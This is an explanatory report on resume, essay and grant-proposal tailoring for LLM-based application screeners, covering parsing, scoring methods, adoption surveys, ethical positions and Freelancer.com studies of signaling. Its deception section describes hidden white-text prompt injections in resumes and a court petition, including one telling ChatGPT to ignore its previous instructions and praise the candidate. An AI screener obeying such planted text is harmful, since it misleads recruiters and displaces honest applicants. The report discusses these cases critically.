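# How applicants tailor resumes, essays and grant proposals to automated language model screeners

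## How software screens applications and how applicants adapt

Popular employers, universities and research funders receive more written applications than their staff can read carefully. Employers have long handled the volume with software, usually an applicant tracking system, which receives, stores, searches and sometimes ranks applications. Many of these systems now include a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that can write, summarise, compare and score documents. Some universities also use software to score essays, and some funders use it for a first triage of grant proposals. In this report, the screener is whatever sorts the applications first, which is usually software, and a person in that role is called a human reviewer.

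Tailoring an application means changing its wording or emphasis to suit a particular reader or posting. People did this for human readers long before employers used software to screen applications, but an LLM can now tailor a resume to every posting in seconds. Jones (2026), in *Jobseekers writing their CVs for robots rather than humans, study suggests*, reported on research by the jobs site CV-Library, which found that applicants were changing their resumes because they thought AI might read them. CV-Library also worried that competing to beat AI could make it harder for candidates to stand out.

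### From file to shortlist

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides screening into five stages. Software extracts the contents of the resume and the job posting (parsing), turns both into a form it can compare, scores the match, and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist, before a person makes the decision.

*Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the resume parser that Alibaba runs in its own hiring platform. The parser converts each resume to PDF, extracts the embedded text along with its position on the page, and runs character recognition on any images. The extracted words are in no reliable order. About 20% of resumes have several columns, and software that reads straight across such a page will insert a sidebar of skills into the middle of a job description. To prevent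 this, a second program marks out the blocks on the page, and the parser sorts the blocks and then the lines inside each block. A small LLM then sorts the text into fields: name and contact details, employers, job titles, dates, descriptions of the work, schools and degrees. Finally, the parser discards any job whose employer and title it cannot find in the original file, because LLMs sometimes add jobs that aren't in the resume.

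Resume parsers extract some fields more accurately than others. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted fields that are right with the share of true fields that the parser found; 1 is perfect. On 100 real resumes, their system scored 0.964 overall, against 0.817 for a commercial parser called Bello. When they gave Claude 4 the raw text without the layout step, it scored 0.986 on dates but only 0.548 on long descriptions of work. Within their full pipeline, Claude 4 scored 0.854 on those descriptions. A weaker parser will usually get the dates right but may garble the work descriptions, which applicants tailor most. This supports the standard advice to use a single column and plain headings, though the advice matters less when the employer has a good parser.

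The software then scores the application, and the method varies by vendor. Workday's *Concept* (2023), a guide for administrators of its widely used hiring software, describes a feature that derives a list of skills from the application and another from the posting, then rates the overlap as strong, good, fair or low. Skills that the posting marks as required count for more. Recruiters can open the rating to see a list headed "Skills Not Found". The calculation ignores how recently the applicant acquired a skill, how long they used it, and their total years of work, so a summer of database work counts as much as a decade of it.

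Greenhouse, another hiring software company, first has the hiring team choose and weight skills (Greenhouse recommends four to six). The team can also add job titles, industry and years of experience as criteria. The software places each applicant in a group from "Strong match" down to "Limited match" and sorts each group by application date. A recruiter then sees the sorted list, opens a resume with the matching terms highlighted, and advances or rejects the applicant.

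### Keyword matching and LLM scoring

The oldest way to score a resume is to count how often certain terms appear in it. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) traces this method to early tracking systems, which searched for exact matches of skills or positions.

Suppose a posting for an accountant lists five terms: accounts receivable, budget forecasting, stakeholder management, SQL (a language for querying databases) and regulatory reporting. An applicant has done all five. Her resume mentions SQL and regulatory reporting by name. It also records that she "collected unpaid customer invoices", "projected next year's spending for three departments" and "kept department heads and auditors informed". Let $m_i$ be 1 if term $i$ appears in the resume and 0 if it does not, and let $w_i$ be the weight of that term. The match is

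$$\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

An applicant whose resume contains two of the five terms in a job posting scores 40% if the terms have equal weight. If the employer marks the three missing terms as required and counts them double, her score falls to 2 out of 8, or 25%. If she then replaces three of her phrases with the posting's terms, she scores 100% under either weighting, though she has gained no skill.

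Later methods are meant to close this gap. Punzi and colleagues describe an intermediate method that still counts shared words but weights them. They also describe a bigger change, in which the software turns each document into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the software scores the match by the angle between them. Crosschq's *Resume Screen* works roughly this way. In the newest method, an LLM reads both documents and judges the match.

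An LLM can connect "collected unpaid customer invoices" with "accounts receivable" because both phrases often appear in the same contexts in its training text, such as job adverts, textbooks and company manuals. A program that only counts words compares the letters, so it misses the connection. *AutoScreen-FW* (Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima, 2026) gives the example of keyword methods that fail to match "software developer" with "software engineer", though the job is the same. Vendors also advertise this improvement. On its *Talent Fit* help page, Jobvite tells recruiters that the product will match "TA" to "Talent Acquisition".

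So our accountant's first resume should do much better with an LLM than with a word counter, and she should gain less by rewording it. But an LLM that reads a whole document can respond to anything in it, including length, tone, order and polish. How freely it can do so depends on the product. PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* describes an LLM that only picks out skills and fixed code that then computes the score, so fine phrasing can help only by changing which skills the LLM picks out. Lever's *Talent Fit AI Brief* describes a more open-ended process, in which the software removes identifying details from the resume, then instructs an LLM to act as a recruiter and evaluate the fit.

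Some evidence suggests that models respond to surface features such as wording. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave nine LLMs, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5, pairs of resumes with equal qualifications but different wording and demographic cues. The models often picked a winner when they should have declared a tie. Because the wording and cues changed together, the study cannot show that wording alone caused this. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) also suggests that surface features matter. Its cover letters differed visibly depending on which model wrote them, with average length ranging from 288 words for DeepSeek-R1-8B to 370 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

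### What applicants change

"Tailoring" covers a lot of ground, from moving a line up the page to lying. The accountant could do any of the following.

| Kind of tailoring | In the accountant's resume | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to stress | Puts the invoice work first and drops a summer job | Emphasis |
| Borrowing the posting's terms | "Collected unpaid customer invoices" becomes "managed accounts receivable" | Wording |
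| LLM rewriting | A model recasts each line to fit the posting | Wording, and sometimes fact by accident |
| Full LLM drafting | A model writes the whole resume from rough notes and the posting | Wording, and fact wherever the model fills a gap |
| Invention | Claims a forecasting job she never had | Fact |
| Hidden text | Pastes the posting into the file in white type | Only what the software extracts |

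The most important distinction is between changing an application's wording and changing its facts. An edit changes only the wording if the sentence still describes the same work. College Recruiter's *The new arms race* similarly distinguishes optimisation from falsification, and places keyword stuffing and hidden text in a grey area between them. Keyword stuffing is adding terms from a job posting mainly so that software will match them. Hidden text is text that software extracts from a file but a human reader does not see on the page. It can contain keywords or instructions to the employer's LLM. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) examines how common such instructions are.

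A keyword score does not show whether an applicant has the skills listed on a resume. Suppose a second accountant knows SQL and regulatory reporting but nothing else on the list. If he adds the other three terms anyway, his score also rises from 40% to 100%. The first applicant's rewording corrected the screener's mistake, while his created one. Whether tailoring improves or worsens selection therefore depends on how many applicants are like her and how many are like him.

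LLMs also blur the line between rewording a claim and inflating it in a way that older tailoring did not. When an applicant asks a model to make a resume stronger, "helped prepare the budget" may become "led budget forecasting", and the applicant may not notice the change or may notice and leave it. It also helps to reserve "AI-written" for text that an LLM mainly produced, because the applicant has shaped the claims in it much less than those in text the LLM only corrected or lightly edited.

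Past the Bots' *2 in 3 Job Seekers Claim They've Been Rejected by AI* (2026) cites a Huntr survey in which 42% of respondents said they would use AI to exaggerate or misrepresent parts of a resume if it helped them get an interview. The question was hypothetical, and Past the Bots sells resume checks, so this is weak evidence about how many people actually do it.

### How many employers and applicants use AI

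Published figures for employers run from about a quarter to about 90%, mostly because they measure different things.

SHRM, the American professional association for human resources staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. In the survey, 39% of respondents said their organisation used AI somewhere in human resources, and 27% said it used AI in recruiting. AI was used in human resources at 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees, but only 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers also receive a large share of all applications, so the share of applications handled with AI is probably higher than 27%. However, SHRM did not weight the sample, and it gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. Its recruiting figure also includes AI used for tasks like scheduling interviews.

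Surveys by companies that sell resume-building or hiring tools report higher numbers. HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* covers an August 2025 survey by Resume.org, a resume-building site, of 1,399 US workers who knew their company's hiring practices. It found that 57% of companies used AI in hiring and that 79% of those used it to review resumes, or 45% of all the companies. *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, from the resume builder MyPerfectResume, puts AI use in hiring decisions at 73%, based on a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US human resources staff. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a figure of nearly 80% from Resume Genius, a third resume builder. Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) found that 77% of human resources leaders use AI weekly or daily, but this figure doesn't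 measure how many use it to screen applicants. Castleman and colleagues repeat a claim that roughly 90% of employers filter or rank applicants with such tools, but qualify it with "allegedly".

None of these vendors is neutral. A resume builder gains customers when applicants fear automated screening, and Hirevue sells AI hiring tools to employers who don't want to fall behind. The phrase "use AI" in the polls is also vague enough to include a manager who asks a chatbot to polish a job advert. Public data support only a rough guess that between a quarter and a half of US employers had AI in some part of resume screening by early 2026, with a much higher share among the largest employers.

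The figures for applicants are less reliable. Hirevue reports that 71% of candidates write resumes with AI, but the survey it describes is of more than 3,100 hiring managers, and the report describes no sample of candidates. It is plausible that a majority of candidates use AI. Even if 71% is right, the figure combines people who used AI to correct punctuation with people who pasted in a job posting and submitted the output unedited.

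### Does software reject most resumes unseen?

Much job-search advice rests on the claim that applicant tracking systems reject 75% of resumes before a person sees them. Milder versions appear in respectable sources such as Oregon State University's *Why You Didn't Hear Back* (2025), which tells students that these systems "quietly reject" job seekers. ResumeGeni, a resume vendor whose writer spent 12 years at the job site ZipRecruiter, traces the 75% figure to a 2012 marketing pitch by the company Preptel.

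The usual rebuttal also rests on thin evidence. Williams (2025), in *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth*, reported on interviews that the resume company Enhancv held with 25 US recruiters. According to GeekWire, 92% of them said their system did not automatically reject resumes over formatting, content or design. The other 8%, or two recruiters, used automatic rejection for things like a missing licence, work authorisation, location or a very low match score. The sample is too small to establish how common automatic rejection is, though the interviews can show how recruiters work.

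In MyPerfectResume's larger survey, 65% of respondents said that AI rejects some applicants before a person sees them, but most of them put the share at half or less. Of all respondents, 26% said that up to a quarter of applicants are rejected this way, 25% said a quarter to a half, 11% said a half to three quarters, and 3% said more than three quarters. If we use the top of each range and count everyone else as zero, the average employer in the survey rejects about 30% of applicants automatically. That average gives small and large firms equal weight, so the share of all applications could be higher. Still, the estimate is well below 75%, even though the company has an incentive to exaggerate the threat.

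Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as rejection by software. Many systems ask screening questions on the application form, such as whether the applicant holds a nursing licence, and a wrong answer can trigger an immediate rejection. Enhancv describes Greenhouse's automatic rules as working on these answers, separately from any match score. Rewording a resume won't get past such a rule, but a manager filling in a survey may well call it AI. The best-known anecdote, from the discrimination suit Mobley v. Workday, is ambiguous in the same way. The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case* recounts that the plaintiff got one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. It's hard to believe that a recruiter read that application, but the timing doesn't show whether a form answer or a score caused the rejection.

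Ranking matters more for tailoring than automatic rejection does. Greenhouse states that its matching tool never rejects or advances anyone automatically, and that resumes the software cannot analyse go to a group marked for manual review. In Workday, however, a file in an unsupported format can show up as "Low". Neither system guarantees that a person will read a resume. Say 400 people apply and the recruiter opens the top 60. The accountant with the 40% match is in the lower half of the list, though no rule has rejected her. A week later the recruiter fills the post and rejects all the remaining applicants at once, which Greenhouse's software allows, without anyone having read her resume.

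## Four views of tailoring and the points on which they differ

People who argue about tailoring often have different kinds in mind. A Taipei Times columnist (2024) asked managers, professors and other professionals about applicants who use AI, and their reactions ranged from "That's cheating!" to "That's smart." Monica Parker-James, an associate dean at Boston University's business school, told the columnist the rules were "super-unclear to everybody".

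Most published arguments support one of four positions: easy tailoring makes applications less informative, writing help is fair, the screener is at fault, or some tailoring is deception. These positions overlap more than the tone of the debate suggests.

### Cheap tailoring destroys information

Judd Kessler, an economist at the Wharton business school, argues in a column for Knowledge at Wharton that a tailored cover letter has become a prerequisite and no longer sets anyone apart, because anyone can now produce one in minutes. A good letter used to take hours. It showed that the applicant could write one and also that they wanted this particular job, since few people would spend an evening on a job they didn't care about. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that reveals ability because it is easier for able people than for others.

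The loss is worst for employers who have little other information about applicants. In the Tuck School's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Dartmouth economist Anaïs Galdin explains that employers on the freelance site Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so anything they learn beyond the price is valuable. Galdin and Silbert (2025) estimate in *Making Talk Cheap* that if written proposals carried no information, employers on the site would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often.

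This can happen without anyone behaving badly. Jon Stross, a co-founder of Greenhouse, told WorkLife (2024) that a candidate who applies to 100 jobs is acting in their own interest, but that this burdens the recruiter. Applicants can also end up worse off. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models a market in which AI helps weaker applicants imitate stronger ones. The stronger applicants then need a much better letter to stand out, and the extra work can outweigh the work AI saves, even if employers can still tell the two groups apart.

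### Writing help is fair

All of this assumes that good writing was evidence of how well an applicant could do the job. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, point out that a surgeon's skill at polishing a resume with AI need not reflect surgical ability. They use the example to explain why polished applications can mislead employers, but it applies equally to resumes polished by hand. If employers could never learn much about a surgeon's ability from good prose, a tool that gives everyone good prose removes a distraction.

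The best evidence for this view comes from *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023). The paper contrasts a "signaling view", in which good writing is itself a sign of ability, with a "clarity view", in which it just helps the employer see what the applicant can do. In June and July 2021, about 481,000 people began registering on an online labour market. The researchers randomly gave half of them a tool that underlined errors and suggested fixes to spelling, grammar and style. Among the 194,700 who completed a profile and got the site's approval, 3.3% of those with the tool found work within a month, against 3.1% of those without it, an increase of 8%.

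If the tool had disguised weak workers, employers should have been disappointed afterwards, but their private ratings averaged about 8.84 out of 10 for both groups. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only about 7% of the hires in the treated group were extra hires. If each of those workers had been a full point worse, the average would have dropped by about 0.07, which is roughly one standard error and too small to detect. The study can therefore rule out that the extra hires were terrible, but not that they were somewhat worse.

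The tool also did much less than an LLM does. Van Inwegen and colleagues explain their results with a model in which low-productivity workers cannot produce a good resume however hard they try. That assumption is reasonable for a grammar checker, which can only tidy what someone has written, but much less so for a program that can write the whole resume from a job posting.

Stacie Haller, chief career advisor at ResumeBuilder.com, told SHRM that job seekers have long used resume writers and coaches and that ChatGPT is "only today's version". Her company helps people build resumes, so it has an interest in the answer, but the argument has some force because applicants who could afford a coach already had an advantage, and a chatbot offers something similar to those who couldn't. In the 2021 experiment, the tool improved weak writers' resumes most. It also improved spelling more for non-native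 English speakers than for native speakers, but the data were too noisy to show whether non-native speakers also gained more jobs from it.

### The screener is at fault

MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026) excerpts a column by the recruiter Deepali Vyas, who argues that employers have built systems that reward people who can talk to machines over people who can do the job. Vyas was writing about applicants who hid instructions to the software in tiny white type, and did not blame them for it. In GBH's *AI is screening your resume* (2025), Hilke Schellmann, a journalist and professor at New York University, calls the tools buggy and biased and concludes that applicants need to rethink their resumes. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) accuses employers of hypocrisy, since those that ban applicants from using AI often use it to screen them and will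 expect many of them to use it at work.

Most research on gaming has two players, an applicant who tries to look good and an evaluator who tries to see the truth. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) adds society as a third, because the evaluator may also be pursuing its own interests. The paper sorts applicants by whether they pass the test (the set $P$), whether the evaluator wants them ($I_e$), and whether society would want them selected ($I_s$).

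Laufer and colleagues' main example is a law firm that uses golf to find recruits from affluent families. A strong law student who has never played takes lessons, talks golf with a partner at the firm, and gets the job. She is in $P$ and $I_s$ but outside $I_e$. In a two-player account, she has gamed the firm. Laufer and colleagues argue that taking the lessons may be ethically acceptable because it is a way to push back against an unjust test.

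Resume screening is usually less extreme than the case of the law firm, which wants the wrong thing. An employer searching for "accounts receivable" typically wants what anyone would want, a competent accountant, but has a poor way of finding one. $I_e$ and $I_s$ largely agree, and the error is in $P$. When a qualified applicant tailors her resume to get past that error, the employer gains as well. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) formalises a similar point with a model in which a firm may want a rule that pushes unqualified people to acquire the skill but leaves cosmetic changes open to qualified people whom it would otherwise miss.

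### Some tailoring is deception

Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, was reviewing applications for an engineering job when he changed the font on one resume to black and found a hidden line at the bottom. It told ChatGPT to ignore its previous instructions and call the candidate exceptionally well qualified. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) opens with this story, and many recruiters consider it reason enough to object to hidden instructions. Wake Forest University's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* warns its graduates that such a trick could keep them from getting an interview.

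*AI Prompt Injections*, by lawyers at the US firm Mintz, puts hidden text in the same category as an attempt to manipulate a court. It describes a Brazilian case in which two lawyers hid white text in a petition, telling the court's AI not to challenge it, and the court fined them. It also notes that most hidden text in resumes consists of things like copied job descriptions and fabricated skills or credentials, not instructions to the software.

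An essay in GeekWire discusses the defence that lying to the software gets applicants to a person, to whom they can then present themselves more fully. The simpler reply is that the recruiter relies on the software's output, so the lie reaches a person anyway. Some people would also reply that anyone who lies to a chatbot will lie to an interviewer, which may be true but is a guess about character.

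Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define gaming in a way that covers this conduct but not all tailoring. They define it as socially undesirable behaviour that wins someone an unwarranted positive outcome. Using knowledge of the system to become better qualified, or to avoid an unjustified rejection, does not count. They also argue that nobody should take an employer's complaints about gaming at face value, because an employer can use them to keep a bad system secret.

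### Which views fit together

One can consistently blame the screener and still call hidden text dishonest. In one of the cases that Laufer and colleagues list, a candidate with a weak record lies about her experience and passes a law firm's test. The test is as unjust in her case as in the others, but neither the firm nor society gains from hiring her. A bad test can excuse applicants it would have wronged, but this candidate is not one of them.

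Writing help can also be fair to each person who uses it and still leave employers with less information. Van Inwegen and colleagues concede that they expect such tools to "ruin" writing as a signal, if it ever was one. The main disagreement is over how much employers could learn from writing before these tools. They have lost something important if a polished letter mostly reflected ability and interest, but if it mostly reflected schooling and free time, they have lost little and many good applicants have gained.

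### Three cases

It is easier to judge whether tailoring is ethical by looking at specific edits. For each edit, we can ask whom it misleads, what it misleads them about, and whether everyone could make it openly.

A career adviser tells the accountant from the previous section, whose resume mentions unpaid customer invoices, to write "accounts receivable" and remove the icons. Universities publish similar advice. Syracuse University's *8 resume hacks that will get you noticed by applicant tracking systems* (2025) tells students to spell out acronyms, because software might not recognize "RA" as "Resident Assistant". These edits mislead nobody, and employers can read the advice too. If every applicant followed it, the software would make fewer mistakes.

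Now suppose she gives her resume and the posting to an LLM, which rewrites every line and drafts a letter, and she checks that all of it is true. The employer learns nothing false about her work, but might take the prose as a sample of her writing, or the careful letter as proof that she badly wants the job, and could be wrong about both. How serious this is depends on what the employer infers. It hardly matters for an accounting job, but it is deceptive for a job in communications or where the posting forbids AI. An employer who assumes that everyone uses an LLM will infer very little from the prose, so both the deception and the advantage fade as the practice spreads. Everyone could do this openly, but few applicants will go first when they don't know how an employer will react.

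In *If AI Can Easily Game Hiring Processes, Maybe It's Time to Rethink*, the ethics columnist Cherepanova (2025) accepts using AI to prepare for an interview but questions using it to perform in one. By that standard, using an LLM to rewrite a resume looks like preparation, while using one on a writing test would be performance.

The last case is the second accountant, who again claims the three skills he lacks, this time in white type. A recruiter who relies on his perfect score is misled about his skills. Other applicants are harmed too. College Recruiter gives the example of keyword stuffing that lifts a resume from 21st place to 5th, which moves sixteen other people down a place. The accountant can't do this openly, because it only works if the recruiter doesn't see the text. If everyone did it, every applicant would score 100% and the ranking would be worthless.

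If the first accountant hid the same three terms, all of them true of her, she would give nobody a false belief about her skills. But she would get the same score by putting them in plain view, so hiding them gains her nothing, and a recruiter who finds them has good reason to distrust the rest of her resume.

Many real edits are harder to classify than these. Kozlowska (2021) summarises research by Ziewitz on British consultants who help websites rank higher in search results. The consultants often worked in a grey area between good and bad practice, even though search companies like Google publish guidelines on which techniques they accept. Many job applicants have no such guidelines.

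### The factual disagreements

Much of the remaining dispute is factual, starting with whether applicants' writing was informative before LLMs. Galdin and Silbert conclude that it was, while van Inwegen and colleagues found no sign that it was. But Galdin and Silbert measured how closely a proposal fitted one job, whereas van Inwegen and colleagues' 2021 experiment mostly corrected errors in general profiles. Tailoring to a posting could have revealed effort and interest even if spelling revealed almost nothing.

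Blaming the screener also makes sense only if machines respond to wording more than people do. If wording sways recruiters just as easily, applicants would have the same incentive to tailor without the software, and returning to human reviewers wouldn't remove it. Researchers could test this by giving software and recruiters the same applications, varying the wording while keeping the qualifications fixed.

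The views also imply that different people benefit. If writing help is fair, capable people who write badly should gain most, but if it destroys information, weaker workers should gain at the expense of stronger ones. Qian and Yu's model suggests that people who are good at producing impressive applications would gain, whatever their other abilities. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found no evidence that AI-written letters had changed overall matching rates or wages on Freelancer.com, but this doesn't show who gained, because the same number of jobs could have gone to different people.

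Finally, people disagree about whether written applications can be fixed. Kessler would have employers rely on signals that AI can't easily replicate, such as a former employer's recommendation or an hour spent meeting someone for coffee. Galdin suggests hiring a person for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. Qian and Yu would keep written material, but only as an optional route for applicants whose credentials don't already get them in. The right remedy depends on what went wrong. Better software can fix a screener that doesn't recognise "accounts receivable" when it's described in other words, but it can't recover the information that came from the hours applicants used to spend on a letter.

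## Whether cheap tailoring makes applications less informative

The economist Michael Spence introduced the idea of a costly signal in a model published in 1973. Economists have mostly applied it to education, but it works the same way for letters.

Suppose 100 people apply for the same kind of job, and half of them are able, though employers can't see which half. A tailored letter takes an able applicant one hour to write and a less able applicant four. Employers favour people who send tailored letters, and any applicant would spend up to three hours to get that better chance of a job. Able applicants therefore write tailored letters, while less able applicants send generic ones. All 50 tailored letters come from able people, so employers are right to favour them.

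Employers learn from the fact that an applicant bothered to write the letter, and its contents hardly matter here. But effort alone doesn't make the letter informative. If it took each of 100 applicants two hours, they would all write one, and employers would learn nothing from those 200 hours of work.

Now suppose an LLM reduces the time it takes to tailor a letter to zero. All 100 applicants send tailored letters, and half of them are able. The employer already knew that proportion, so she stops favouring tailored letters. Each able applicant saves an hour of writing but loses an advantage worth three hours.

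A tool that only halves the writing time does less damage. The letter now takes an able applicant half an hour and a less able one two hours. It is worth three hours of work at first, so every less able applicant wants to write one. As more of them do, the letter becomes weaker evidence of ability and its value falls. If that value is proportional to the gap in ability between people who send a letter and people who don't, the number of less able applicants writing letters settles at 25 out of 50. Two thirds of tailored letters then come from able people, and a letter is worth two hours, the same time a less able applicant takes to write it.

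### Tailoring on Freelancer.com before and after LLMs

Galdin and Silbert tested whether proposals on Freelancer.com worked like the letters in Spence's model. They used data on about 61,000 small coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, that employers posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and on the 2.7 million applications to those jobs. Each application has a price, called a bid, and a short written proposal. They split the data at the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

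To measure tailoring, they had Meta's Llama 4 Maverick compare each proposal with its job post and answer nine questions, scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions are about the particular job, such as whether the worker has read the details and understands how complex the task is. The other four are about general quality: relevant skills, evidence of experience, clear English and a professional tone. The job-specific answers count double, so the score is

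$$s = \frac{18}{28}\left(2c\sum_{i=1}^{5}\text{custom}_i + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\text{generic}_k\right),$$

which runs from 0 to 18. Here $c$ is normally 1, but it drops to 0 if the proposal differs by less than 4% from another one by the same worker, so that pasted text earns no credit for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

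They measured effort as the time between a worker first opening the job post and submitting the application. Before ChatGPT this averaged 1.47 minutes, far less than a cover letter that takes an evening. Still, the proposals a worker spent longer on tended to score higher than the same worker's quicker ones, so the pattern isn't just better writers taking more time.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated how employers chose among applicants, allowing for bid, reputation, country and time of arrival. Before LLMs, one standard deviation more tailoring improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Employers valued the job-specific part of the score but placed no detectable value on general writing quality. They had good reason to value tailoring, since among 8,185 hired workers, each extra point went with a 1.6 percentage point higher chance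 of finishing the job with a five-star rating. This was largely because workers who tailored more had also put in more effort.

After LLMs, the picture changed.

| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Cut in bid worth as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
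| Cut in bid worth as much as one standard deviation more reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Higher chance of a five-star finish per point of tailoring | 1.6 percentage points | 0.3, indistinguishable from zero |

The third row understates the change, because a standard deviation now covers more points. One point of tailoring was worth about $9 before and about $3 after. The second row shows that proposals' scores became more spread out with LLMs, rather than more alike, but employers could no longer use them to tell who would do good work.

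The platform's own writing tool helps explain why. From April 2023, paying members could generate a proposal with one click, and by 2024 these proposals averaged 11.9 points, more than double the old average for all proposals. Among these generated proposals, those that took longer scored lower. Effort still predicted finishing the job with a five-star rating almost as well as before, but employers can't see effort and could no longer infer it from the text.

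The timing suggests that LLMs reduced the advantage of a high score. Before ChatGPT, a score three points higher went with a 30% to 40% better chance of getting the job. That advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the platform launched its tool. Employers might also have paid less attention to all proposals because the average job drew 63 applications after ChatGPT, up from 29 before. But more applications wouldn't easily explain why tailoring stopped predicting performance among the workers who were hired.

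### A simulated market without signals

None of this shows whether employers ended up with worse workers. LLMs may also have changed how productive freelancers are and which tasks employers post. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market, estimated it only on data from before ChatGPT, and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. Their results are therefore predictions about the pre-ChatGPT market, not measurements of what happened after 2022.

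Each worker in the model has an ability $a$ and a cost, which is the lowest payment she would accept for the job. She chooses a bid and an amount of effort $e$. Effort reduces her payoff by $e^2/(2\exp(a))$, so the same effort reduces it less for abler workers. More effort tends to produce a more tailored proposal, though chance also plays a part, and the employer uses the proposal to guess her ability. The researchers estimated abilities and costs by finding the values that would make the bids and times in the data sensible choices. The inferred abilities had a correlation of 0.55 with tailoring scores. Reputation, country and time of arrival together explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so an employer without proposals would know very little about which workers were good.

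The 19% drop in hiring of the most able fifth, mentioned earlier, comes from this simulation. Employers also hire the least able fifth 14% more often. Workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost fare worst. Their chance of being hired falls by 24%, because they can no longer show that they are worth the money and can't afford to underbid anyone. Ability and cost have a slight positive correlation in these data (0.19), so when price matters more, employers hire more of the less able workers.

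The average winning bid falls by 5%, from $108.02 to $102.68, and the chance that an employer who is still looking hires anyone falls by 1.5%. Workers' surplus, meaning what they gain from the market beyond their costs, falls by 4%. Employers' surplus rises slightly, by less than 1%, because they hire weaker workers but pay them less. Total surplus falls by 1%.

The model predicts a big change in who gets the work but a small loss overall. The small loss probably depends on the setting, because freelancers bid against dozens of rivals and prices fall when quality does. An employer who offers a fixed salary would get a weaker worker for the same pay.

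The 19% figure also depends on how Galdin and Silbert measure ability. They infer it from effort, assuming, as Spence's model requires, that effort is easier for more able people. The link between effort and five-star ratings supports this, but a good programmer who rushed a proposal because she had ten more to send would count as less able. The simulation also gives employers no new way to learn about applicants. Real employers would look for one, so the true shift in hiring is probably smaller than 19%.

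### What happened when some workers got a writing tool

Cui, Dias and Ye, in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of Freelancer.com's tool on 19 April 2023 more closely. Only workers with a "Plus" membership ($8.95 a month) or higher could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. This allowed a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change among workers with access to the change among workers without it. If tailoring had risen by five points in the first group and three in the second, the estimated effect of access would be two points.

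OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks earlier, and people who pay for a better membership may also be quicker to pay for GPT-4. Cui, Dias and Ye therefore allowed for GPT-4 affecting the two groups differently, but assumed that the difference had stabilized within a month. If paying members were still starting to use GPT-4 in May, the estimated effect of the platform's tool includes some of GPT-4's effect.

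The study measured tailoring by how much vocabulary the cover letter shared with the job post, giving more weight to rarer words. In 2.5 million applications from 17,759 workers, access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. Most workers with access didn't use it on most applications, so the effect of using it was much larger, at 1.36 standard deviations.

Access also raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by 0.43 percentage points. For applications that used the tool, the estimated gain was 3.56 points on a base of about 7%, an increase of roughly half. This result was significant at the 10% level but not at 5%, and it faded after two months, perhaps because employers learned to recognise the tool's letters. The estimates for job offers were too noisy to be useful. Because applicants compete for the same jobs, part of the difference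 in callbacks may come from workers without the tool losing them.

Access helped weaker writers more. Workers whose earlier letters were the most tailored gained 27% less tailoring than those whose letters were the least tailored. This helps good workers who write badly, but it also shrinks a difference that employers had been using to choose among applicants.

Only about 17% of applications used the tool, yet the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51% across the whole market, and the link with job offers by 79%. A minority of users can do this because employers can't tell which letters had help and so have to discount all of them. Cui, Dias and Ye express this with a formula for how productive an employer should expect a worker to be, given a letter of quality $h$:

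$$E[q \mid h] = \mu_0 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\bigl(h-\mu_0-A\,g(h)\bigr).$$

Productivity has mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\tau^2$, and luck adds variance $\sigma^2$ to the quality of letters. The tool raises a letter's quality by $A$, and $g(h)$ is the chance that a letter of quality $h$ was written with the tool. Suppose that $\mu_0=0$, $\tau^2=\sigma^2=1$ and $A=1$, and that half the workers have the tool. Before the tool, an employer who saw a letter of quality 2 would estimate the worker's productivity at 1. Afterwards, there is a 68% chance that such a letter had help, so the estimate falls to 0.66. A worker who wrote the letter unaided is therefore rated about a third lower than before. A worker who used the tool to raise a letter from quality 1 to quality 2 is rated at 0.66 instead of 0.5.

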